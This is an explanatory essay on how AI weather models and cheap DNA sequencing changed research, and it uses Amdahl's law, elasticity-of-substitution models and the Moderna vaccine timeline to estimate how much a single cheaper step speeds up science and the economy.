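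Huawei's Pangu-Weather and Google DeepMind's GraphCast, both published in 2023, showed that AI models could forecast the weather. According to a timeline by GEWEX (2026), an international climate research project, Pangu-Weather predicted storm tracks more accurately than ECMWF's physics model, and GraphCast had comparable skill. Weather services began using AI models within about two years. ECMWF (2025) put its own into daily operation on 25 February 2025 and on 1 July added an ensemble of 51 slightly different AI forecasts, which shows the range of possible weather. That December, the US weather agency NOAA launched a version of GraphCast that it had trained further on American data (Shi, 2026).

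The new models need far less energy and computing than physics models. ECMWF estimates that its AI model uses about 1,000 times less energy per forecast than the physics model. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025) report in *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications* that NOAA's AI model needs about 0.3% of the computing of the main American physics model.

Part of NOAA's saving in computing comes from using a grid about twice as coarse. When Wang and colleagues compared ensemble forecasts at the same resolution, the AI version needed 9% of the computing, so the saving was about 11-fold, not 300-fold. NOAA's figures also leave out the energy used in training, according to TechSpot. And weather services still have to do data assimilation, which Bauer and colleagues described as a sizeable part of the computing needed for a forecast.

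AI has improved the accuracy of weather forecasts much less than it has reduced the computing they need. Haiden and colleagues put the lead of the best AI models over ECMWF's physics model at about a third of a forecast day for conditions in the upper air. Forecasts have historically improved by a day per decade, so this lead equals a little over three years of progress. ECMWF reports a larger gain for rain, of up to a full day. Its AI model's errors are 5 to 15% lower for most variables over the two weeks ahead. The model also predicts the paths of tropical cyclones better but tends to underestimate their strength. ECMWF's *AIFS ENS becomes operational* reports that the AI ensemble was worse than the physics ensemble at predicting wind speed near the ground.

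Later versions have extended the lead to new kinds of forecast. The 2026 upgrade's errors in predicted wave height are around 10% smaller than the physics model's, according to Clare, Hahner and colleagues in *Implementation of AIFS v2*. Snell reported in *AIFS-SUBS* (4 December 2026) that an experimental AI model matches ECMWF's physics ensemble from the second week of the forecast to the sixth. But *Machine learning is revolutionizing weather forecasting* (2026) reports that scores for global forecasts are improving more slowly than they did at first.

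AI forecasts take far less computing than conventional ones but are only slightly better. This isn't surprising, because both kinds of model start from the same imperfect estimate of today's weather, and the errors in it grow. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) examines how much those errors matter. Researchers adjusted the starting conditions of past forecasts until an AI model reproduced the weather that followed. The model then showed useful skill at 33 days or more, over twice the conventional limit of about two weeks. Nobody can do this for a real forecast, because the adjustment requires knowing the later weather. The adjusted conditions may also partly compensate for faults in the AI model. But the result suggests that better starting data could extend forecasts much further.

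Physics models currently supply nearly all the data used to train AI weather models, and they also supply the starting point for each new AI forecast. The usual training set is ERA5, a reconstruction of the world's weather since 1940 that ECMWF made by running data assimilation over old observations. ECMWF's *ERA6 reanalysis is in production* (2026) notes that the centre has produced such reconstructions since the early 1980s, long before anybody planned to train an AI on them. Crystallographers similarly built up the Protein Data Bank before it became the training data for AlphaFold.

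Because of this dependence, changing the physics model can make an AI model less accurate. When ECMWF prepared to change its physics model in 2026, Clare and colleagues found that starting the old AI model from the new physics model's data raised its temperature errors by up to 20%. They had to train the AI on the new data to fix this. Haiden and colleagues likewise found that AI's lead shrank over time unless the models were retrained on recent data. NOAA's combined ensemble of 31 physics forecasts and 31 AI forecasts beat either group alone on all the main atmospheric variables, though it predicted hurricane strength less accurately than the physics ensemble.

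AI forecasts may not always need ERA5 or a starting state from the physics model. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes a prototype that uses neither and learns only from observations. It reads the latest 30 hours of measurements and can produce a forecast within minutes of new ones arriving. It currently uses only some of the available observations. If it becomes as accurate as the existing systems, weather services could save much of the cost of data assimilation too, though they would still need the satellites and balloons.

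Weather forecasting thus shows that researchers don't always need to program the equations if they have enough checked examples. Predicting climate is harder because the future will differ from the examples. The climate modeller Gavin (2026) reports in *AI and climate modeling update* that AI models of the atmosphere do well at the short forecasts they were designed for, but give widely differing and mostly unreliable results in simple tests, such as warming all the oceans by the same amount. For instance, they have learned that tomorrow's weather usually resembles today's, and they keep predicting this even when a sudden warming should change it. None of them can yet calculate how much the climate would warm if carbon dioxide increased.

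AI may speed up climate research more by helping people build physics models than by replacing those models. Most climate models are old Fortran programs that can't use modern graphics chips, and some groups have spent years and millions of dollars rewriting theirs. Gavin writes that researchers showed in August 2026 that AI agents could quickly translate a complete ocean model into a form that runs on those chips, without compromising the physics.

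## How cheap did DNA sequencing become, and what did it speed up?

The cost of sequencing a human genome fell from nearly $100 million to a few hundred dollars in about 20 years. This was much faster than the steady, decades-long fall in the price of computing. The sharpest drop came suddenly, between 2008 and 2012.

A genome is all the DNA in a cell's nucleus. One copy of the human genome has about three billion bases, the chemical units A, C, G and T. Sequencing means finding their order. The usual methods can't read a chromosome from end to end, so laboratories break the DNA into fragments, read those, and have a computer put the pieces in order.

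### From one fragment to millions

Frederick Sanger's method of 1977 dominated sequencing for almost three decades. A chemist mixes many copies of one DNA fragment with free bases and an enzyme that builds matching strands from them. A few of the free bases are altered so that no further base can attach, and each strand ends wherever the enzyme happens to add one. The mixture comes to contain strands of every length, each with a dye that shows its last base. An electric field pulls the strands through a gel, and the shortest move fastest. If the strands of one to six bases end in G, C, A, T, C and A, the sequence is GCATCA.

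Each such read covers 500 to 900 bases of a single fragment. Reading three billion bases six times, to fill gaps and catch errors, takes about 36 million reads of 500 bases. Good machines handled 96 fragments at once, so a genome took 375,000 runs. Robots and better dyes made each read cheaper, but doubling the number of reads still took roughly twice as many samples and machines. *Rise of the Machines* (Gresham and Kruglyak, 2008) describes the warehouse-sized facilities needed to sequence whole genomes.

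The method that replaced Sanger sequencing reads millions of DNA fragments at once. A technician fixes the fragments to a glass surface, where an enzyme copies each one into a cluster of identical strands. The machine washes all four bases over the glass. Each base carries its own coloured dye and a removable block that stops a second from attaching, so every strand gains exactly one base. A camera photographs the surface, and the colour of each cluster shows which base it gained. A chemical then removes the dyes and blocks, and the cycle repeats.

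Sequencing one base in every cluster took only one wash and one photograph, so manufacturers could cut the price per base by packing more clusters onto the glass, with little extra chemistry.

Each read was very short, though, at first only 30 to 36 bases. Length was limited because some strands miss a cycle and fall out of step with their cluster, which blurs its colour. If 99.5% of strands stay in step at each cycle, 83% are still in step after 36 cycles, but only 8% after 500. Such short pieces are hard to assemble from scratch, but laboratories could match them to the finished sequence from the Human Genome Project. Cheaper sequencing therefore relied on that first, expensive genome.

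### The price of a genome

Since 2001, the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) has tracked the costs of the sequencing centres it funds. The figures below come from *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*, by Wetterstrand and LoTempio.

| Date | Cost per human genome |
|---|---|
| September 2001 | $95,263,072 |
| October 2007 | $7,147,571 |
| April 2008 | $1,352,982 |
| January 2009 | $232,735 |
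| January 2010 | $46,774 |
| January 2012 | $7,666 |
| January 2015 | $3,970 |
| October 2015 | $1,245 |
| May 2022 | $562 (probably $525) |

The cost of sequencing a genome fell 13-fold in the six years before October 2007, more than 900-fold in the next four and a quarter years, and about 15-fold in the ten years after that. NHGRI dates the sudden drop to January 2008, when its centres' figures began to reflect the new machines instead of Sanger's method. Within six months, the cost of reading a million bases fell from $397 to $15. The cost of a genome fell less because the new machines read DNA in shorter pieces, so they have to cover each base about 30 times instead of six.

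The last genome cost in the series, $562, is probably listed under the wrong date. A genome read 30 times over should cost 90,000 times as much as a million bases. After 2015, Wetterstrand and LoTempio's tables fit that ratio only if each genome cost is moved three reporting periods earlier, which puts the $562 in August 2021. Komadina's *The Evolution of DNA Sequencing Costs*, which uses the institute's data, gives $525 for 2022. The total fall is about 170,000-fold using $562 and about 181,000-fold using $525. It would have been about 1,300-fold if sequencing had only kept pace with computer chips, which double in power about every two years.

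The starting cost also depends on what is counted. *Stepping stones in DNA sequencing* (Stranneheim and Lundeberg, 2012) compares James Watson's genome, which took two months and $1 million, with the Human Genome Project, which took 11 years and $3 billion. But the project's budget also paid for maps, new technology and the genomes of other species. NHGRI puts the cost of the first human sequence alone at $500 million to $1 billion, and estimates that a second one in 2003 would have cost about $50 million. NHGRI's cost series is also partly hypothetical, because for years the sequencing centres mostly sequenced other things and the institute calculated what a human genome would have cost at the same rate.

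Since 2022 the lowest figures have come from manufacturers. Illumina, the largest, claimed $200 per genome as of 2024, according to Front Line Genomics. The commercial chief of its rival Ultima Genomics says in The Scientist's *High-Throughput and Cost-Effective Sequencing Takes Center Stage* that the company started at $100 and went down to $80 a year later. In October 2026 it announced a $60 genome (Ultima Genomics, 2026).

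These prices assume that the machine is always busy. Ultima Genomics says its largest machine can read more than 60,000 genomes a year, and few laboratories have that many samples. Still, at least one project has had a low price in practice. The University of Minnesota Genomics Center's *Ultima UG100 WGS* describes a 2025 project that read about 900 human genomes for the same cost as using a chip that checks only selected positions. Members of the public pay more. Human Longevity (2026), for example, sells a clinical-grade genome for $599.

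### What the price leaves out

NHGRI's figures cover labour, chemicals, machines, overheads and initial data processing. They leave out quality checks, managing individual projects, and all later analysis. That analysis includes matching the reads to the reference genome, listing where the person differs from it, and interpreting the differences. A typical person differs from the reference at four to five million places, of which perhaps one or two explain a rare disease.

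A Scottish study, *Continuing the sequence?*, added up the cost of each step in diagnosing a child by sequencing the child and both parents. The total was £6,625 per family in 2018.

| Step | Cost per family | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Sequencing | £3,060 | 46% |
| Data analysis | £1,684 | 25% |
| Data storage | £540 | 8% |
| Interpreting variants | £305 | 5% |
| Everything else, including recruitment and DNA extraction | £1,036 | 16% |

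Free sequencing would have left a bill of £3,565, so it would have made the diagnosis less than twice as cheap.

Other estimates vary widely. *The cost and cost-effectiveness of whole-exome and whole-genome sequencing*, a systematic review, found detailed costings of £2,114 to £4,423 per genome in 2024 pounds, including analysis and clinical interpretation. *Next‐Generation Sequencing in Infectious‐Disease Diagnostics* cites about $3,400 for a clinical genome. *Characterizing sensitivity and coverage of clinical WGS as a diagnostic test* reports about $600 from DNA extraction to final report, but its breakdown lists only chemicals, labour and wear on equipment, not data storage. *Micro-costing of genetic and genomic testing in oncology* found similar gaps in cost studies of cancer tests, which often left out data analysis and management or hid them in overheads.

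### Rare diseases

Cheap sequencing helped most with diseases caused by a fault in a single gene. Geneticists traced Huntington's disease to a region of chromosome 4 in 1983 and needed another ten years to find the gene. Without cheap sequencing, they had to follow the disease through large families, narrow down the region, and search it piece by piece.

In 2009 Sarah Ng and colleagues found the gene for Miller syndrome, which deforms the face and limbs, by sequencing the exomes of only four patients from three families. The exome is the roughly 1.5% of the genome that codes for proteins. After they discarded variants already known from healthy people, only one gene had both copies damaged in all four patients.

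The number of discoveries grew less than this example suggests. Jessica Chong and colleagues counted an average of about 166 new disease genes a year between 2005 and 2009, and 236 a year between 2010 and 2014. The rate rose by about 40%, while the cost of sequencing a genome fell more than a thousandfold. This comparison somewhat understates the effect of sequencing, because geneticists had already solved many of the easier diseases, and the pace might well have dropped without the new machines. But to solve a very rare disease, geneticists also need a second or third patient with the same faulty gene, and cheaper sequencing doesn't increase the number of people who have the disease.

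Sequencing sped up diagnosis more. In the pilot of England's 100,000 Genomes Project, patients had typically spent about six years looking for a diagnosis. Genome sequencing found one for 25% of the 2,183 families. A British study of about 13,500 children with severe developmental disorders found diagnoses for 41% of them. For critically ill patients, a Stanford team cut the time from blood sample to diagnosis to 7 hours 18 minutes in its fastest case, published in 2022. Sequencing can replace years of referrals when doctors already know what a variant does, but most families in the English pilot still had no diagnosis afterwards.

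### Pregnancy, epidemics and cancer

Prenatal testing shows how a lower price can create a new use. A pregnant woman's blood contains free-floating DNA fragments, and often about 10% of them come from the placenta. A fetus with Down's syndrome has three copies of chromosome 21 instead of two, which raises that chromosome's share of the fragments by only 5%.

The test counts DNA fragments. Chromosome 21 normally supplies about 1.3% of them, or 1,300 out of 100,000. Down's syndrome would add 65, but chance typically shifts the count by 36, so a test using 100,000 fragments would be unreliable. With 10 million fragments, the normal count is 130,000, Down's syndrome adds 6,500, and chance typically shifts the count by about 360. Reading 36 bases from each of 10 million fragments would have cost about $143,000 at NHGRI's October 2007 rate for raw sequence and $32 at its January 2012 rate.

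Two groups showed in 2008 that sequencing DNA from a pregnant woman's blood could detect Down's syndrome in the fetus, and companies were selling the test by 2011. In a 2015 study of nearly 16,000 women, it found all 38 cases, while standard screening found 30. It gave false alarms in 0.06% of the other pregnancies, compared with 5.4% for standard screening, so far fewer women needed an invasive test to rule the condition out. This is the clearest case of cheap sequencing quickly reaching large numbers of patients, and it required no new knowledge of what genes do.

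Sequencing also helped people track infections. The first SARS patients fell ill in November 2002, and a Canadian laboratory published the virus's genome in April 2003. For Covid, that interval was only weeks. Zhang Yongzhen's team in Shanghai received a sample on 3 January 2020, had the genome two days later and released it on 11 January, and vaccine designers started work at once. But the Canadian laboratory had needed only about a week to sequence the SARS virus once it had material, so most of the months saved came from recognising the outbreak and finding the virus sooner. Cheaper sequencing made a bigger difference afterwards, when laboratories shared more than 15 million genomes of the Covid virus and could watch new variants spread. Fast sequencing is useful for bacteria too. Stranneheim and Lundeberg point to a dangerous outbreak of *E. coli*, for which a machine with modest output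 but a two-hour run was very useful.

A team in St Louis published the first complete genome of a patient's cancer in 2008. By 2018 the Cancer Genome Atlas, a large American project, had profiled tumours from about 11,000 patients across 33 types of cancer. Doctors now sequence many tumours to choose a drug, but often no drug matches the mutations they find. Haslam, Kim and Prasad estimated that in 2020 about 14% of US patients with advanced cancer were eligible for a drug that targets a genetic change in their tumour, and about 7% would respond to one.

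### A treatment for one child

In 2025, a baby's DNA sequence led to a new treatment within months. KJ Muldoon was born in August 2024 with a severe shortage of CPS1, a liver enzyme that helps the body dispose of ammonia. About half of babies with this condition die in early infancy. Sequencing showed that one of his copies of the CPS1 gene had a single wrong base that cut the enzyme short.

Rebecca Ahrens-Nicklas, Kiran Musunuru and their colleagues in Philadelphia designed a gene editor to correct that base. They tested it in cells and mice and checked its safety in monkeys. US regulators approved its use for this one patient within a week. KJ received the first of three doses in February 2025, when he was about six months old. He could then eat more protein and needed half as much of his ammonia-lowering medicine. His doctors did not call it a cure. They did not take a liver sample, so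 nobody knows how many cells the treatment corrected.

Much of the work was done before KJ was born. Biochemists knew what the enzyme did, other researchers had invented the editing method, and doctors could deliver it in fatty particles that collect in the liver. The team had also practised on similar mutations. Because the treatment was for one dying child, nobody had to run a trial with hundreds of patients.

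An earlier case turned out less well. In 2017 doctors in Boston sequenced the genome of Mila Makovec, a girl with a fatal brain disease, and designed a drug for her mutation within about a year. The drug reduced her seizures, but the disease had already done great damage, and she died in 2021.

### What the genome project's leaders expected

Francis Collins, who led the American part of the Human Genome Project, made predictions for 2010 and 2020 in talks around 2000 and in a 2001 article with the geneticist Victor McKusick in the medical journal *JAMA*.

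| Forecast | Year | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive tests for up to a dozen common conditions | 2010 | Companies sold them from 2007, but most predicted disease weakly |
| Ways to reduce the risk for several of these | 2010 | Mostly advice that suits everyone, such as exercise |
| Many family doctors practising genetic medicine | 2010 | Few did |
| Genetic testing of embryos widely available | 2010 | Largely correct in rich countries |
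| US laws against genetic discrimination | 2010 | Congress passed one in 2008, covering jobs and health insurance but not life insurance |
| Genetic tests of drug response standard for many drugs | 2020 | Routine for a few, such as the HIV drug abacavir |
| New gene-based drugs for diabetes, high blood pressure and mental illness | 2020 | Almost none |
| A molecular profile of every tumour, with treatment to match | 2020 | Common for some cancers, such as lung cancer, but far from universal |

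Collins's most accurate predictions were about embryo testing and the law, neither of which required anyone to understand a common disease. In 2010 he conceded in *Nature* that the Human Genome Project had not yet directly affected most people's health care. Forecasts about the technology were much more accurate. In 2004 NHGRI aimed for a $100,000 genome in five years and a $1,000 genome in ten. The cost per genome at its centres was $70,333 in October 2009 and $1,245 in October 2015.

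### Thousands of tiny effects

Around 2000, many geneticists hoped that a modest number of common genetic variants would explain much of the inherited risk of diseases such as diabetes. They looked for these variants with genome-wide association studies, which compare many people's DNA to find variants that are more common in those with a disease or trait. Most of these studies used chips that check several hundred thousand known variants. Sequencing helped mainly by identifying the variants to put on the chips.

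An early success encouraged researchers. In 2005 a study of only 96 people with age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness, and 50 people without it found a variant that raised the risk about sevenfold in people with two copies. But the disease was unusual because it strikes late in life, so the variants behind it largely escape natural selection. Selection tends to remove variants that do serious harm before people have children, so those variants rarely become common.

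Small effects take enormous studies to detect. Because a study tests about a million independent variants, geneticists accept a result only if chance would produce it less than once in 20 million tests. For a trait such as height, the number of people needed for an even chance of finding a variant is roughly

*N* = 30 / [2*p*(1 − *p*)*b*²]

Here *p* is the variant's frequency and *b* is the effect of one copy, measured in standard deviations of the trait. Suppose half of all copies of the genome carry a variant that adds one millimetre to height per copy. The standard deviation of height is about 68 millimetres, so *b* is about 0.015, and the study needs roughly 275,000 people. For a variant with half the effect, it would need four times as many.

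Biobanks, which store samples and health records from large numbers of people, made such studies possible. UK Biobank recruited 500,000 volunteers between 2006 and 2010 and has since had nearly all their genomes sequenced in a £200 million project, or about £400 each. At the 2001 price, this would have cost $47 trillion. In 2022, a study of 5.4 million people from many biobanks and other collections found 12,111 variants that affect height. Together they explained about 40% of the variation in height among people of European ancestry, and much less among others. A 2024 study of type 2 diabetes, with 2.5 million people, found 1,289 separate genetic signals.

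These studies greatly increased what geneticists know about inheritance, but explaining a signal is hard. Neighbouring variants usually pass from parent to child together, so a study often can't tell which of several dozen is responsible. About 90% of the signals lie outside the parts of genes that code for proteins. Many probably affect when and in which cells a gene is active, and that gene may be some distance away.

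Gresham and Kruglyak anticipated part of this problem in 2008. They said that nobody given the unlabelled genomes of James Watson and Craig Venter, two of the first people sequenced, could tell which was whose, let alone which of the millions of differences mattered.

Working out how a variant affects the body can take years, as the best-known obesity variant shows. In 2007 researchers found that adults with two copies weighed about three kilograms more than those with none. The variant lies inside a gene called *FTO*, so for years many laboratories studied that gene. In 2015 Melina Claussnitzer and colleagues reported that the variant instead increases the activity of two other genes, *IRX3* and *IRX5*, hundreds of thousands of bases away, and makes developing fat cells store more energy and burn less. They confirmed this by editing the variant's single base in human cells. Over those eight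 years, the cost of sequencing a genome fell roughly 7,000-fold.

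## If one step of research becomes almost free, how much faster is the whole?

Researchers took eight years to explain the *FTO* variant, and cheaper sequencing could directly save only the part of that time they spent sequencing. The computer designer Gene Amdahl made a similar argument in 1967 about machines with many processors. The processors can share some parts of a program, but other parts have to run in order, and those soon limit the speed of the whole program.

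### Amdahl's law

Suppose a research project takes one year and a single step takes up a share *p* of it. The other steps take 1 − *p*. If the step becomes *s* times faster, it takes *p*/*s* of a year, and the project takes (1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*. Dividing the old time by the new one gives the speedup of the whole project, *S*:

*S* = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

The same formula applies to costs. Suppose a step makes up 5% of a project's cost and becomes 170,000 times cheaper, as sequencing did. The new cost is 0.95 + 0.05/170,000, or 0.9500003 times the old one, so *S* is 1.053 and the same budget pays for about 5% more research. The first tenfold price cut alone would have paid for 4.7% more. Cutting the cost of all the other steps by 6% would have saved more than making this one free.

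The result depends much more on *p* than on *s*. In the Scottish study, *p* was 46%, so even free sequencing would have cut the cost of a diagnosis by less than half. If a step makes up 95% of the cost, making it free lets the same budget pay for 20 times as much work.

A step's share of the total cost also shrinks as its price falls. In 2001, a study that needed one human genome and $1 million of other work would have spent about 99% of its money on sequencing. The price cuts since then would have made the whole study 96 times cheaper, but nearly all of that gain would have come before the genome's price fell to $100,000. A step can also take up much of a project's money but little of its time, so a tool may make research much cheaper without making it much faster.

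### Doing more of the cheap step

Amdahl's law assumes that every project still needs the same amount of every step, but a laboratory may do more of the faster step and less of the others. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily it can do this. If one input becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, buyers use about σ% more of it relative to the other. The inputs are complements if σ is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1.

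Economists often put this into a constant-elasticity production function:

*Y* = ((1 − *p*) × *X*^*r* + *p* × *Z*^*r*)^(1/*r*), where *r* = (σ − 1)/σ

*Y* is the output of research, *Z* is the amount of the cheap step, *X* is the amount of everything else, and *p* is the cheap step's initial share of spending. *Y*, *Z* and *X* all start at 1. If the laboratory keeps spending the same amount on each step, *X* stays at 1 and *Z* rises to 170,000.

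When σ is ½, *r* is −1 and the formula becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*Z*). This is Amdahl's law with *Z* in place of *s*, so output again rises 1.05-fold. When σ is 1, the formula would divide by zero, but as σ approaches 1, output approaches *X*^(1 − *p*) × *Z*^*p*, which is 170,000^0.05, or about 1.8. When σ is 2, *r* is ½ and output is (0.95 + 0.05 × √170,000)², or about 465.

The laboratory can also move money between steps, just as the barnacle laboratory could spend its savings on more panels. If it always chooses the best mix, its output per dollar rises by a factor of ((1 − *p*) + *p* × *s*^(σ − 1))^(1/(σ − 1)).

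| Elasticity σ | Output if spending on each step stays the same | Output if the laboratory moves money freely |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| ½ | 1.05 | 1.11 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 465 | 8,501 |

Amdahl's law appears twice in the table. Amdahl's own case is in the top row, where every project needs the steps in fixed proportions and researchers use what they save to start the next project.

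The same price cut can therefore add 5% to output or multiply it by several hundred, depending on how well the cheap step can replace the others. If the elasticity of substitution were 2, a laboratory that moved its money freely would spend more than 99.9% of its budget on sequencing. Biologists have not done this, so sequencing can't be that good a substitute for the rest of their work.

### From a genome to a vaccine in 342 days

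Moderna's Covid vaccine is a good test of Amdahl's law because its designers worked very fast and the date of almost every step is public. Pharma's Almanac (2020) gives the early dates from a company announcement, and NIAID's *Phase 3 Clinical Trial of Investigational Vaccine for COVID-19 Begins* (2020) gives the start date of the large trial.

| Date in 2020 | Event | Days since the genome |
|---|---|---|
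| 11 January | Chinese scientists publish the virus's genome | 0 |
| 13 January | Moderna and US government scientists settle the vaccine's design | 2 |
| 7 February | Moderna finishes the first batch for human trials | 27 |
| 24 February | Moderna ships the batch after testing it | 44 |
| 16 March | The first volunteer receives a dose | 65 |
| 29 May | The second phase of trials begins | 139 |
| 27 July | The third phase begins | 198 |
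| 18 December | US regulators authorise emergency use | 342 |

The design took two of the 342 days, or 0.6%. If a computer had produced it instantly, the vaccine would have arrived 1.006 times as fast. Even if Moderna had done everything before the first dose instantly, the vaccine would still have taken 277 days, which is 1.23 times as fast.

Two days was enough only because government scientists and Moderna had already worked on a vaccine for MERS, a related virus. Moderna also used messenger RNA, which gives the body's cells instructions for making a viral protein. As Gigafact explains, manufacturers of such vaccines don't have to produce weakened viruses or proteins first. This probably saved months before the first dose, but it did little to shorten the trials.

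The trials were fast by normal standards too. The previous record for a new vaccine is usually given as about four years, for mumps in the 1960s. Companies normally wait for the results of one phase before paying for the next, because most candidates fail. *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, describes how the vaccine companies overlapped or combined phases instead. Some ran certain animal studies alongside the human trials or relied on data from earlier vaccines of the same type. They also began large-scale manufacturing before they knew whether their vaccines worked. The US government had committed about $13 billion to developing, making and distributing Covid vaccines by the end of 2020.

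None of the companies skipped the small early trials. Before starting its third phase of trials, Moderna (2020) needed safety and antibody results from people who had received both doses, a safety report from the second phase, and evidence that the vaccine protected animals. The second phase had 600 volunteers and the third was planned for 30,000, according to *Potential of Immune-Related Therapy in COVID-19*.

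Volunteers in the third phase received two doses 28 days apart, and researchers then monitored them for about two months. These waits took up roughly three of the nearly five months between the start of the third phase and authorisation. Researchers also couldn't tell whether the vaccine worked until enough volunteers had caught Covid. More money could pay for more volunteers, so that enough infections occurred sooner, but it couldn't shorten the gap between doses.

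Amdahl's law assumes that each step starts only after the previous one ends, but the vaccine makers saved much of their time by overlapping steps. The total time then depends on the longest chain of steps that must be done in order. Manufacturing, for example, added a lot to the cost but much less to the delay, because it ran alongside the trials.

### Weak links in the economy

Economists who study AI and growth often call a bottleneck a weak link. In an article quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), Charles Jones of Stanford illustrates the idea with the space shuttle Challenger, which was lost in 1986 because a rubber seal failed.

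Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, apply the constant-elasticity function to research itself. In their model, new ideas come from a large set of tasks, each done by either people or machines. They find that the effect of automating some of the tasks depends on σ:

- When σ is below 1, automation gives a one-time boost to output. Under their usual assumptions, long-run growth then returns to its old rate because it still depends on the number of researchers.
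- When σ is 1, the same automation raises the growth rate permanently.
- When σ is above 1, growth explodes even without further automation, because machines can make up for any shortage of people.

They treat the first case as the natural one, because the last would have produced explosive growth from ordinary investment in machines. Even in the first case, growth can be permanently faster if machines take over a constant share of the remaining tasks each year, because the same number of researchers can then concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks.

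This concentration makes the model more optimistic than Amdahl's law. Suppose σ is ½ and machines do half of all research tasks for free. Researchers then have twice as much time for each remaining task, and only half as many tasks limit output, so output quadruples. Amdahl's law would give a factor of two. If machines do 90% of the tasks, the model gives a factor of 100 and Amdahl's law gives 10. The model's figures assume that researchers can switch to any task, but a crystallographer can't easily start running clinical trials.

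Automating every task could in theory make growth explode, but Aghion and his co-authors see obstacles even then. They compare AI to a much better fisherman at a pond that holds no more fish than before. Some essential inputs also face physical limits. Computers have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, while power plants have improved only modestly, partly because thermodynamics limits how much heat they can turn into work.

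Jones has since tried to quantify the weak links. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he notes that a desktop computer user now has 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s but is not 100 million times more productive, because somebody still has to decide what to calculate and which hypothesis to test. In a talk summarised in Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), he and Christopher Tonetti estimated that unlimited free software would make the US only about 2% richer, because software is about 2% of its economy.

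*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3. Most studies find that machines and workers are complements, with elasticities of roughly 0.3 to 0.7, and Jones and Tonetti argue that the figure for individual tasks must be lower still. They also note that computers' share of business income rose from 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, although computing power has grown enormously. We would expect this of a complement, because its price falls faster than its use grows.

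In their simulations, if AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth rises to only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, incomes become infinite around 2060. Even in the second case, growth takes decades to explode because machines must first take over the last human tasks.

These forecasts are rough. Jones and Tonetti estimated how many tasks machines had taken over in each period by asking ChatGPT's research tool, a step they call heroic. Their elasticity also comes from whole industries, and the elasticity between sequencing and clinical trials could be quite different.

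*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) argues that disagreement about weak links largely explains why economists expect so much less from AI than the people who build it. *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario Jones considers, because it predicts earlier automation. That is mainly a disagreement about *p*, the share of tasks machines will be able to do, and the history of instruments offers little evidence about it.

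### Searching in a better order

A tool can also help by improving what it passes on to the next step, as the barnacle laboratory's dish test did. *AI in Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2025) describes research as a search through combinations of existing ideas. Thirty ideas can be combined in more than a billion ways, which is too many to try. The paper treats AI mainly as a way to decide which combinations to try first.

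Suppose 100 out of a million molecules would bind to a protein. A chemist who tests them in random order needs about 10,000 tests for each success. If a program ranks the molecules and 50 of the 100 are among its top 1,000, a chemist who tests only those 1,000 needs about 20 tests for each success. Cheap predictions have replaced nearly all the expensive tests, so the two are close substitutes in this case.

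Agrawal and his co-authors write the productivity of science as a product of four terms:

productivity = α × β × γ × δ

The terms stand for how well a team generates questions (α), ideas (β) and experimental designs (γ), and how well it tests them (δ). Doubling any one term doubles the total, which seems to allow much larger gains than Amdahl's law does. But a term that measures a chance of success can't exceed 100%, just as a perfect dish test could never get more than 20 good coatings out of 20 panels. If a team is bad at choosing questions, the low α also reduces the total.

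The paper assumes that human judgement will remain hard for AI to match for about ten years, especially where data is scarce. If that is wrong, AI could improve all four terms at once, and the gains would multiply.

### Are ideas getting harder to find?

A gain in research productivity may be hard to notice if research is getting harder at the same time. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) define research productivity as the growth rate of some useful quantity divided by the number of researchers working on it. If twice as many researchers produce the same growth, productivity has halved. They found that keeping up the regular doubling of transistors on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

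In *The great productivity stagnation*, Warsh reports an estimate that research productivity halves every 13 years across the US economy as a whole. This is a fall of about 5% a year, so a one-time 5% gain from a tool would make up for roughly one year of decline. A 1.8-fold gain would make up for about 11 years, and a 465-fold gain for about 115.

Research productivity has also fallen in medicine, though not steadily. Bloom and colleagues compared the years of life saved by progress against cancer with the number of studies published. MIT Sloan reports that productivity since the 1970s fell by a factor of 1.2 when Bloom's team counted all studies and 4.8 when it counted only clinical trials. But productivity rose between 1975 and the mid-1980s, so research in a field can get easier before it gets harder. Eroom's law describes a steeper fall for new drugs.

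The decline in research productivity depends partly on how productivity is defined. In *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, a review for the OECD, Clancy finds considerable agreement about the data but notes that the result holds for productivity measured in a particular way. Each doubling of a chip's transistors adds more of them than all the earlier doublings combined. So even though each doubling takes more researchers, each researcher may still add more transistors than before. Agrawal and his co-authors make the same point about ideas in general.

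Computers, simulation and sequencing all spread while research productivity was falling. They didn't reverse the fall, but they may well have slowed it, since nobody knows how fast productivity would have fallen without them.

### When a cheap step changes the work

All these formulas can leave out work that people take on only because a tool has become faster. In 1988 the computer scientist John Gustafson objected to Amdahl's law on the grounds that people who get a faster computer usually run a bigger problem in the same time, instead of the old problem in less time. If a laboratory still spends 5% of its time on sequencing after sequencing has become 170,000 times faster, it does 0.95 + 0.05 × 170,000, or about 8,501 times as much work as before. This calculation counts every extra genome as worth as much as the first, which is rarely true.

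Laboratories did use more sequencing. Illumina's annual sales rose from about $570 million in 2008 to about $4.6 billion in 2022, while the price of a genome fell more than a thousandfold. Computers' share of income fell as they got cheaper, but spending on sequencing grew much faster than overall spending on medical research. By the test that Jones and Tonetti apply to computers, then, sequencing doesn't look like a strong complement. However, much of the new spending came from hospitals and testing companies, so it is better evidence of new uses than of faster research.

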